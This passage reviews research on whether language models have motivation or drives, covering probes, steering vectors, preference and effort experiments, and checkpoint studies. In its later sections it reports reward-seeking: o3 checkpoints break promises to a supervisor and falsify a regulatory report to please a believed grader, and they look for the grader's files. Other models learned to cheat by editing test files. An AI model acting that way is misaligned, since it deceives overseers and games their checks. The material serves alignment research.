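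Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained with rewards for correct answers, normally solved 75.2 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. The researchers set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 5. Accuracy fell to 20.3 per cent on average, and to 1.2 per cent for layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy at 74.6 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen by Wanda, an established way of finding the important parts of a network, left it at 65.8 per cent on average.

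The damage was also selective. With the value neurons in layer 2 zeroed, reasoning suffered much more than factual recall:

| Test | What it measures | Normal accuracy | Value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

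Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and not conclusive evidence of causation. They don't know whether probes trained on different solutions would pick out the same neurons. The chosen neurons may also overlap with those whose activations are unusually large, and zeroing such neurons could disrupt a network regardless of what they encode. The contrast with factual recall doesn't rule this out, because an early error has many more chances to spoil the answer in a long chain of reasoning than in a short reply.

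Before the model has written anything, the value neurons' forecasts are modestly accurate, scoring 0.67 on average across four models and two tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length scores 0.62, and for the smallest model it beats the neurons on both tests. The neurons may partly encode how hard a question looks.

Even if the neurons estimate success, falling accuracy is the wrong measure of motivation. An animal that has lost its motivation stops trying, though it may still know how to do the task, whereas a model that writes out a wrong solution has lost some of its ability.

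In another test, the researchers had a model write four candidates for each next paragraph and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3 per cent across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent when they picked one at random. The activations therefore contained information that could improve the solutions, but the improvement came when a search procedure outside the model used it.

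### An axis of doing well or badly

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, studied how reward training affected models' internal activity. They trained several models to navigate a maze of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. A set square brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt marked ordinary floor. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji gave the same results, so the choice of emoji can't explain them.

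The researchers used a trained model's activations to compute one vector for moves that led to reward and another for moves that led to punishment. They then steered the model with these vectors on tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made the model describe itself in negative terms, refuse requests, express uncertainty and second-guess itself to a pathological degree. This vector also aligned with negative emotion concepts and made words for failure and impossibility more likely. The reward vector had the reverse effects, and the two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions.

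Han and colleagues call this line a functional welfare axis, an internal estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. They use "functional" to limit the claim to behaviour, and they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

The axis existed before the model was trained on the maze. When the researchers added the vectors from a trained model to one that had never seen the maze, they got the same effects. According to *How's it going?*, Han's summary of the work, this held even for models that had only learned to predict text. The axis also tracked whether answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions were correct, beyond what the model's confidence would explain. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reward training with training on examples.

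Reward training therefore seems to have attached the maze's outcomes to an estimate that the models already had. Human writing often describes people succeeding or failing, and representing which is happening would help a model predict what they will write next. On that reading, steering towards the negative end makes a model write like someone whose work is going badly. This effect on behaviour is real, but it could occur in a system with no goal of its own.

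It is also doubtful that the training gave the models a general preference for the rewarded emoji. When a reader asked about this, Han said the results were unclear and he thought the model did not "like" the emoji outside the maze, though his team had not studied the question rigorously. The tendency apparently stayed in the maze, so it falls short of a drive.

Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, reports an independent replication that is still in progress. It measures the cosine between the two vectors in the later layers, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are unrelated. The cosine was −0.54 for Qwen3-4B and −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, but +0.09 for a Llama model that never mastered the maze. Early in training, it was +0.15 for Qwen3-14B. The vectors therefore seem to become opposed as a model learns the task, but one failed run is weak evidence that mastery is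 the cause.

### Representing value and being moved by it

An estimate of success can concern the model's own progress or the worth of an option available to it, and only the second would lead it to choose one thing over another. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) separated the two in Qwen3-8B. They wrote conversations in which a player guesses a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They then derived a "value axis" by comparing the model's activations just before and just after the player meets the rule. Steering the model up this axis made it continue with its current approach to a mathematics problem, and steering it down made it stop and reconsider.

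However, when the researchers raised the same axis on one of several words listed in a prompt, the model did not pick that word more often. A second axis, built by comparing whole paragraphs from before and after the first positive feedback, raised the rate at which the model picked the word from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. The researchers conclude that the first axis tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing, and that the second tracks how good something is.

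They also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. After training, the copies chose their word 88 per cent of the time, up from 27, but the word ranked highest on the value axis in only 36 per cent of trials, up from 21. Most of the new preference must have depended on something other than the value axis.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the gap between value and choice in *Represented but Not Used*. In one task, three models had to find a goal on a five-by-five map while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The weakest, Qwen2.5-7B, went back and forth between the same moves in 81 per cent of its runs. Yet a linear probe on the models' activations could usually identify the best move. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model chose a worse move. The model was right and the probe wrong in under 2 per cent.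 In a simulated web shop, the figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent.

The researchers trained the probe on the correct answers, which gave it an advantage. A model might represent only the information needed to work out a move's value, such as where the walls are, and the probe might have learned to combine it. However, the probe stayed accurate when a wall forced a detour, where simply heading towards the goal gives the wrong move.

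Steering provides better evidence of a gap. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe used to read value had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how activations change when value changes, for example when a free square on the map becomes blocked, and pushed in that direction. This changed the choices more reliably, especially in later layers. Combining the probe with this kind of steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's score in the web shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. The best place to read value is evidently not where it affects choices, and much of the value a probe can read has little influence on what the model does.

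*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that, in an exploration game, a model represented uncertainty and its own choice in the earliest layers, but represented how far an option would open up new possibilities only in the middle layers. Its exploration followed uncertainty, perhaps partly because its choice was set before it had computed the other quantity.

A frozen network can still act on value. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. One of its networks rates possible future positions, and these ratings make AlphaGo more likely to play moves that lead to highly rated ones. It does this after training has ended, without receiving any reward. Butlin contrasts such evaluation with a conditioned response, in which reaching a junction simply causes a left turn. AlphaGo's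 designers connected its ratings to its moves, but researchers have to find out whether training made any such connection in a language model.

The best evidence of a reward signal inside a frozen model comes from Gilg and colleagues' work on preferences. They fitted a probe to models' choices between pairs of tasks, then added the resulting vector to the description of one task and subtracted it from the other. In Gemma-3-27B, this moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. The probe's ratings also changed with the model's preferences. It normally rated harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona.

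This is much closer to a motive than an estimate of success is, but the same steering method produced no comparable swing in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe also separated true statements from false ones, so it may measure something broader than preference, something like approval or assent. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) fits that suspicion, since it found that many kinds of evaluative judgment share a single dominant dimension. Choosing between two tasks in a prompt is also only one kind of act, as picking the shorter list was.

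### What would link a signal to a drive

An experiment on a frozen model could draw on both the spoiled-food and salt-lever experiments. Suppose a model has learned to earn points with a certain tool, and the experimenter has found a signal that tracks the points' value. The experimenter then states in the prompt that points are now worthless. The signal should fall immediately, and a model that was working for the points should stop using the tool.

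Next, the experimenter removes the old tool and artificially raises the signal, leaving the prompt otherwise unchanged. If the model now finds another way to earn points while still correctly answering that they are worthless, the signal is moving it towards an outcome without changing its view of the facts. The sodium shortage had a similar effect on the rats at the salt lever.

Two checks would be essential. First, the model should do an assigned task equally well whether the signal is raised or lowered. If it doesn't, the experimenter may only have damaged its abilities, as zeroing the value neurons seems to have done. Second, the experimenter should alter the signal while the model predicts another player's moves, as Llama did on the grid. If those predictions shift as much as the model's own choices do, the signal having a role in prediction would explain both shifts.

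## Whether frozen models work for what they say they prefer

Experimenters can also look for a drive without examining the network's internals. A model with a drive towards some outcome should choose it over the alternatives, do better work when good work brings it about, and keep trying when a first attempt fails. These behaviours should strengthen as the value of the outcome rises. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gives models scenarios with consequences for themselves and applies a similar standard, requiring coherent preferences and trade-offs that change with the intensity of the consequences.

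A test of whether a model works for what it prefers must keep the instructions the same while changing the outcome. Developers train models to do what a prompt asks, so a better essay after the words "try harder" may show only obedience. The test should first measure the model's preferences in separate conversations, then attach different outcomes to the same task in otherwise identical prompts. Adams and Dickinson used a similar method when they made rats averse to a food without changing the lever the rats had pressed to get it.

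Effort is harder to define for a language model than for a rat, because a model does roughly the same computation for every token, whatever the stakes. But it can write more tokens, check more of its work or choose its words with more care, and a judge can compare the results.

### Ratings, choices and performance

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks on a scale from 1 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all much weaker than the strongest models of 2026. The tasks ranged from planning a holiday to counting from 1 to 1 billion. When the researchers asked for each rating again, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.88. The type of task accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in ratings, with coding near the top and repetitive work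 near the bottom.

In a separate test, each model saw 1,500 pairs of tasks, with an instruction to choose one and do it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average than the other. Nahum and colleagues also fitted a curve that relates choices to ratings. Leaving out its constant term, it is:

$$p(\text{choose task 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(m_1-m_2)}}$$

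Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the model's ratings of the two tasks, and $\beta$ measures how closely its choices follow those ratings. For GPT-4o, $\beta$ was 0.111, so a 10-point difference in rating gives a 75 per cent chance of choosing the higher-rated task. For Llama, $\beta$ was 0.020, and the same difference gives only a 55 per cent chance. The researchers stopped each run once the model had explained its choice, so these models never did the tasks they chose, unlike the models in Wang and colleagues' list experiment.

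The models did all the tasks in other conversations, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. On average, ratings given in advance correlated at 0.33 with overall performance, 0.31 with the grade for effort and 0.18 with the length of the answer. The first correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in overall performance.

Ability could explain much of that link. The list included 169 tasks that involve physical actions, which a language model can't perform, and 70 that a model should refuse on legal or ethical grounds. When the models rated separate aspects of their motivation, confidence in doing the task and lack of fear about doing it badly formed one of two main factors, and that factor correlated at 0.80 with overall motivation. A low motivation rating can therefore reflect doubt about ability as easily as a lack of desire to do the task.

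Some ratings seem to come from human writing instead. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, a task that people in an accompanying survey expected a typical human, but not a language model, to be keen on. Across the survey's 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and at 0.39 with what they expected of language models.

Nahum and colleagues then tested ten motivating or demotivating sentences in the prompts. When they attached a promise of $1,000 for success to one of two tasks, the models chose that task 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent without the promise. A sentence calling a task futile cut the figure to 12.5 per cent.

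The promise of money did not improve the work. It raised the reported motivation of all five models and lowered the quality of what they produced:

| Model | Rating, no promise | Rating, $1,000 promised | Performance, no promise | Performance, $1,000 promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 92.5 | 5.77 | 5.48 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 81.1 | 88.9 | 5.65 | 5.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.4 | 84.4 | 5.46 | 5.37 |
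| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 | 69.1 | 5.28 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 | 85.0 | 5.11 | 5.01 |

Gemini is a partial exception, since its answers grew longer and its grade for effort rose slightly, from 5.80 to 5.89. GPT-4o's answers became shorter.

Demotivating sentences had larger effects. Calling the task meaningless lowered GPT-4o's reported motivation to 67.0 and its performance to 5.16, and cut its average answer from 512 tokens to 305. But such a sentence could reasonably be read as permission to do less. The futility prompt came close to an instruction, with the words "there is no point in trying hard". It lowered GPT-4o's performance to 5.52 but slightly raised its reported motivation, to 85.8.

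Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, and that it organises their behaviour much as it does in people. The evidence that motivation affects which tasks models choose is fairly good, but the evidence that it affects their effort is much weaker, because the promise that made a task more attractive also made the work worse.

### Writing for a prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) kept the task the same and changed only what success would bring. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

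They began by asking each model to choose between pairs of outcomes. These were lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries and animals of different species, along with political policies. From the choices they estimated how much the model valued each outcome, using a Thurstonian model, which lets the value of an outcome vary at random around an average. In its standard form:

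$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

$P(i \succ j)$ is the probability of choosing outcome $i$ over outcome $j$, $u$ is an outcome's average value, or utility, and $\sigma$ is the spread around it. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If both spreads were 1 and the utility gap were 1, the model would choose the preferred outcome 76 per cent of the time.

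The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices not used to fit them, and at least 89 per cent for every model and type of outcome. Many of the preferences were unsurprising, such as saving more lives over fewer, but others were disturbing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same work, models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims well above Christians.

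Each model then wrote entries for imaginary competitions: persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. In one competition, the model had to write an essay on whether cities should replace street parking with more bike lanes, and a sponsor would fund a programme to save 60 giant pandas if the essay won. Each comparison used two prompts that were identical except for the prize, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other.

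Three other models judged each pair of entries without seeing the prizes. They read the pair in both orders, and the majority verdict counted. Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 produced a winner. Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons with the same kinds of writing. In one, they urged the model to make the greatest possible effort. In another, they told the model that it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". In the last, they offered a harmful prize, such as research into weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, and compared the results with those from a competition with no stated prize.

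| Comparison | Wins for the first prompt, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize against less preferred prize | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation against no exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize against no stated prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Seven models each did four tasks. The preferred prize did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the exhortation did in 25. After an exhortation, the models' essays were longer, used more rare words and argued in greater depth, none of which changed reliably with the preferred prizes.

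Perhaps the difference between the prizes was too small to matter. If so, the win rate should rise with the gap in utility:

$$\text{win rate}=a+b\,(u_{\text{high}}-u_{\text{low}})$$

Zhou and Ackerman estimated the slope $b$ at 0.0040, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.0123 to 0.0203. A second estimate, which allows for differences between models, tasks and types of outcome, was 0.007 per unit of utility, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.032. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23, so the second estimate implies a rise of about 3 percentage points from the smallest gap to the largest, and the upper limit of its interval implies about 12.5. The slopes therefore don't rule out a modest effect at the extremes, and the overall win rate is stronger evidence against an effect.

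The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* attributes this rate to the policy prizes, for which models apparently wrote worse when they ranked the policy low, but no better when they ranked it high.

Essays written with the exhortation easily beat those written with the ordinary competition prompt, so the models had room to improve on the ordinary prompt. Yet essays written for preferred prizes won only 48.6 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary ones. Letting the models reason before writing did not change this result.

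Standard tests with right and wrong answers are less useful here. Before settling on writing tasks, Zhou and Ackerman tried their strongest exhortation on difficult science, mathematics and coding tests, and the scores did not improve. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Accuracy was 68.6 per cent when the prompt promised 50 cents for each correct answer and 68.1 per cent when it said there was no payment. They conclude that models always work at maximum effort. Zhou and Ackerman's exhortations count against that conclusion, at least for writing. If no prompt can raise a model's score on a test, the test can't show whether the model is indifferent to money or already at its limit.

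### The harmful prizes

How the models responded to harmful prizes may be better evidence of a drive than anything they said they preferred. After Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the remaining entries for those prizes tended to be worse, and in three of the four tasks they were also shorter. So the prize affected the quality of a frozen model's work, even though nobody had told the model to write badly.

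This could come from a drive to avoid contributing to harm. It could also be a partial refusal, triggered by words that training has linked to refusing, which would be closer to a habit than a drive. Zhou and Ackerman chose the outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them, and they didn't try to separate the two explanations.

A version of outcome devaluation could test whether a model is reacting to the words out of habit or working to avoid the harm. The prompt would describe the harmful programme in the same words but add that the sponsor has cancelled it and will give the money to a hospital. The model should still write worse if it is reacting out of habit, but write normally if it is working to avoid the harm. In the reverse test, the prize would sound innocent, and only a fact elsewhere in the prompt would show that it leads to serious harm.

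### How both studies can be right

Nahum and colleagues compared performance on different tasks, while Zhou and Ackerman compared outcomes attached to the same task. A simple equation shows why this matters. Suppose the quality $q$ of a piece of work is the sum of the model's ability at task $x$ and its effort, which may also depend on the outcome $o$:

$$q(x,o)=a(x)+e(x,o)$$

When the task changes, ability $a$ and effort $e$ can both change. A model might report more motivation for coding than for counting to a billion, and also do better at coding, simply because it is good at coding. When only the outcome changes, ability cancels out:

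$$q(x,o_1)-q(x,o_2)=e(x,o_1)-e(x,o_2)$$

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* cited Nahum and colleagues' results as evidence that preferences drive behaviour. The reply made the same distinction and suggested that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do.

The two studies also asked about different kinds of preference, Nahum and colleagues about the work itself and Zhou and Ackerman about distant events such as the rescue of pandas. A model could have a drive to avoid dull work and no drive to save pandas, so the competition results don't count against tedium aversion. An experimenter could test tedium aversion in the same way by making relief from a dull job the prize. For example, a model that wrote a good enough essay would not have to alphabetize a long list. The experimenter could actually deliver this prize later in the conversation, and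 would judge only the essay, which the model writes before learning whether it has won.

A forced choice between outcomes may also reveal a judgement rather than a want. A model asked whether it is better to save 60 people or one cockroach may answer as it would answer a question about ethics. It can rank the outcomes consistently without the ranking affecting an essay it writes about bike lanes.

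In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between recommending an outcome and working for it. At the UK AI Security Institute, they measured how five unnamed frontier models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations. In separate conversations, when a user asked which of two entities to give to, the models' advice closely followed their own rankings, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low.

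In another test, the user was in a competition and would donate the prize money if the model answered questions about a passage correctly. The models' accuracy hardly depended on who would benefit. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, and in one of them accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks with web search and programming tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they had too few runs to detect a small one.

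Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may overwhelm their other preferences when a task involves helping a user. That would also fit Zhou and Ackerman's results. A model with a strong drive to do its assigned task well would write equally good essays for both prizes, so the competition test cannot detect such a drive. Its null result is evidence only against a drive towards the prizes that is strong enough to affect the writing.

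Other tests give the model a cost to weigh against its preference. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let Anthropic's models move between four virtual rooms. Each room held 20 letters on one theme: the model's stated interests, coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. The researchers later added costs and rewards to see whether the models would move elsewhere. Overall, stated preferences and behaviour were reliably correlated, but more closely in some models and conditions than in others.

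Stated preferences can also fail to predict choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' behaviour in the last round of several games with predictions based on separate questions about their preferences. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the model itself earned. Planning ahead can't explain this mismatch, because there were no later rounds to plan for.

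### Whether the models took the prizes seriously

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that a model may recognise that no sponsor exists and no pandas will be saved. The reply was that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. It added that when the models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to accept the scenario, according to two other models that evaluated the reasoning.

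The first point shows that the models processed the description of the prize, but not that they treated it as real. Models often decline to help with harmful projects even in openly fictional settings, so a harmful prize could affect what a model writes even if it doesn't believe the prize is real. The second point is more direct evidence, though a model may not mention a suspicion that affects what it writes. A prize that the experimenter can deliver during the conversation would answer the objection better than either point.

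Another reader asked how people would behave in the same competition. The reply was that human baselines are valuable but were beyond the project's budget, and that the post's point stands without them. That is right for the claim that these prizes failed to motivate these models. But Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that the preferences don't motivate models the way equivalent preferences would motivate living creatures, and this comparison needs human data. Someone who cares more about pandas than cockroaches might still write much the same essay about bike lanes for either prize, especially if the sponsor seemed imaginary.

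### What a test on frozen weights can show

Tagliabue and Dung warn that a negative result is usually weaker evidence than a positive one, because the measure may not work on a language model. Zhou and Ackerman dealt with much of this problem by showing that the same frozen models wrote better after an exhortation and worse when offered a harmful prize, so the test could detect a change in effort. Writing for preferred prizes won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is evidence against a drive, though 65 per cent would have been good evidence for one. The models would not have needed to learn anything during the test to produce either result.

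Comparing a single pair of essays could easily have given the wrong result, since essays written after an exhortation still lost 23 per cent of the comparisons that produced a winner. Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a win rate near one half is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons with a winner. A true win rate of 53 per cent is therefore two standard errors above chance when $n$ is about 1,100.

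Persistence is harder to test than choice or effort, and neither Nahum and colleagues nor Zhou and Ackerman tested it. An experimenter can measure a choice or an essay before the model gets any feedback on it. But to test whether a model keeps trying after a failure, the failure has to appear in its context, which opens a live reward channel. If the model then tries another route, it may have a drive that is still unsatisfied, or it may only have revised its estimate of what the user wants.

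Running more episodes on the same frozen model gives a more precise estimate of a tendency, but it can't show the tendency growing or fading. Belotti and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy stays level over repeated runs, whereas people improve with practice or get tired. Researchers need checkpoints from training to see a response to an outcome appear or disappear.

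## What training runs show about gaining and losing a drive

Developers can save checkpoints at intervals during a training run. A researcher can later load each one, freeze its weights and give it the same test without any reward. Plotting the results against the amount of training shows when a tendency appeared and whether it grew or faded. Because the model receives reward only during training, each test measures what it already tends to do, and differences between the results come from the training between checkpoints.

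Researchers can test a checkpoint without changing it, so they can repeat a test thousands of times. They can also return to an old checkpoint and train two copies of it differently. Animal experiments can only approximate this. A rat tested without food learns something about the absence of food, so each test changes the animal that researchers measure in the next one.

The curve doesn't show what kind of change took place, though. A later checkpoint may follow instructions better or reason at greater length, and either could raise a score meant to measure a drive. A good study therefore includes a comparison that greater ability would affect but the drive would not.

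Murthy and Qian (2025), in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, a post from Harvard's Kempner Institute, followed how models balance frankness against kindness. They borrowed a model of polite speech in which a speaker picks a remark $u$ about the true state of affairs $s$, such as a friend's awful cake:

$$P(u\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

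The three $U$ terms measure how informative the remark is, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it creates the impression the speaker wants to give. The $\omega$ terms are the weights the speaker puts on each, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best remark. Murthy and Qian's team trained every combination of two starting models, two sets of feedback and two training methods, and fitted the weights at evenly spaced checkpoints. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the feedback or the training method.

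A researcher who saves only late checkpoints could therefore miss most of the shift. But these "values" are weak candidates for drives, because they summarise a choice between phrases, and an instruction to make someone feel good changed them drastically in the same team's tests of commercial models.

### Pleasing the grader or doing the job

A model that works for the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its output, is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intended. If the grader rewards honest, working code, both models will write honest, working code. Training can't separate them either, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict gets the full score, which leaves no error for the training update to correct.

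*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

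The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, which another model had written as if a claim about the grader's preference were true. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, which described what the grader rewards but never showed a model acting on it, so there was no behaviour to copy. Stating the preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because the claims were false and often implausible, and a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

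In early attempts, the documents gave only one authority's preference, and models assumed that the others agreed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When its documents said that EU law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted the style. The final method therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers style $f$ and a rival authority prefers the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the gap between the copies:

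$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses style $f$, and $p_2$ is how often the second copy does. A positive gap means the grader's preference outweighs the rival's. Each term is the logarithm of the odds, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a rate is close to its limit.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the authority each version was trained to please. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, perhaps because the original model already did. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing checkpoints than for measuring how reward-seeking any one of them is.

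They then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose during training against all three rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between pairs of rivals changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened those gaps too. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but mixed on two other tests.

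In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and it must then break its word to complete the coding job. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. These are the rates of broken promises, with the gap worked out from the rounded figures:

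| o3 checkpoint | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

A task that tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report gave the same pattern.

The design resembles outcome devaluation, with documents in place of the illness that came between the rats' training and their test. Between reading the documents and taking the test, the late checkpoint got no reward for keeping promises, yet it mostly kept them once it believed that honesty was rewarded. A habit of finishing tasks would have continued regardless of what the documents said. Exposure to the topic of honesty can't explain the difference, because both copies had read a great deal about it. So reward training strengthened a tendency that depends on the outcome the model believes will follow, and the tendency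 still operates when nothing the model does in the test will be reinforced. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that a system has goals only while it is learning from results. It also supports Turner's critics, who expected training to favour models that seek reward.

Implanting the beliefs changed the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a completely frozen model could make the same adjustment. Choosing between two available actions is also a limited sign of flexibility. There is some evidence of more flexibility, since early and late o3 checkpoints also looked for the grader's own files in up to a third of runs on tests aimed at reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues add that they studied a single training run, mostly with short coding tasks, and that models did not always recall the implanted facts.

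Comparing early and late checkpoints doesn't identify which part of training was responsible. Two models from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, narrow it down. Redwood had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for code that passed its tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared them with the unmodified originals on one choice of coding style. Averaged over the three rivals, the gap in the grader's favour rose with Redwood's training from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

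The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow trick for passing tests could not have produced the rise. The researchers conclude that the models had acquired a broader tendency to satisfy the grader. Redwood's training may have strengthened this tendency in gpt-oss-120b rather than created it, since the model already had a gap of 33 points before the training began.

### When the task changes and the action doesn't

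Training can also make behaviour more rigid. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of agents that work through tasks step by step in ALFWorld (a simulated household), ScienceWorld (simulated science rooms) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They took a moment from a recorded run and replaced only the task, keeping the history and current scene the same. For example, if the recorded action was to select a blue product, the new task might require a red one. They replayed each case to check that the old action was wrong for the new task and that the new task was still achievable. Each model gave five responses to each of the 458 cases.

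Most of the agents had learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy recorded responses. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on the small Qwen3-4B, which they also trained the other way. The table gives the share of its responses that repeated the old action:

| Setting | Before training | After copying recorded responses | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
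| ALFWorld | 1.4% | 21.1% | 12.6% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.5% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| WebShop | 10.0% | 8.6% | 34.8% |

Reinforcement learning increased the repetition in all three settings. Copying increased it more than reinforcement learning did in two of them, but slightly reduced it in the shop. Among the other models, which were trained only by copying, Ministral-8B had the largest rise, from 6 to 55 per cent in ALFWorld.

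Failing to read the new task doesn't fully explain this. Liu and colleagues trained one model on examples that restated the task before each action. In one test, it correctly wrote that two cellphones had to go in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as in the original run. They suggest that when the history and scene make the next action predictable, a model can fit its training examples without using the task. Consistent with this, the trained models paid less attention to the words of the task and more to the current scene.

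This clearly resembles habit. As with a well-practised rat, the agents' surroundings stayed the same while the purpose of the action changed, and the old action usually became more common with training.

But the comparison fails in several ways. Experimenters devalue a food by changing what it is worth to the rat, whereas Liu and colleagues changed what somebody else was asking for, without making any outcome the model had been working towards worthless. The test also could not distinguish a habit from a strong drive to finish what the agent had started, since either could lead to the same mistake. And unlike the rat's box, the prompt still contained a history of steps towards the old task, which a model might treat as evidence of what to do next.

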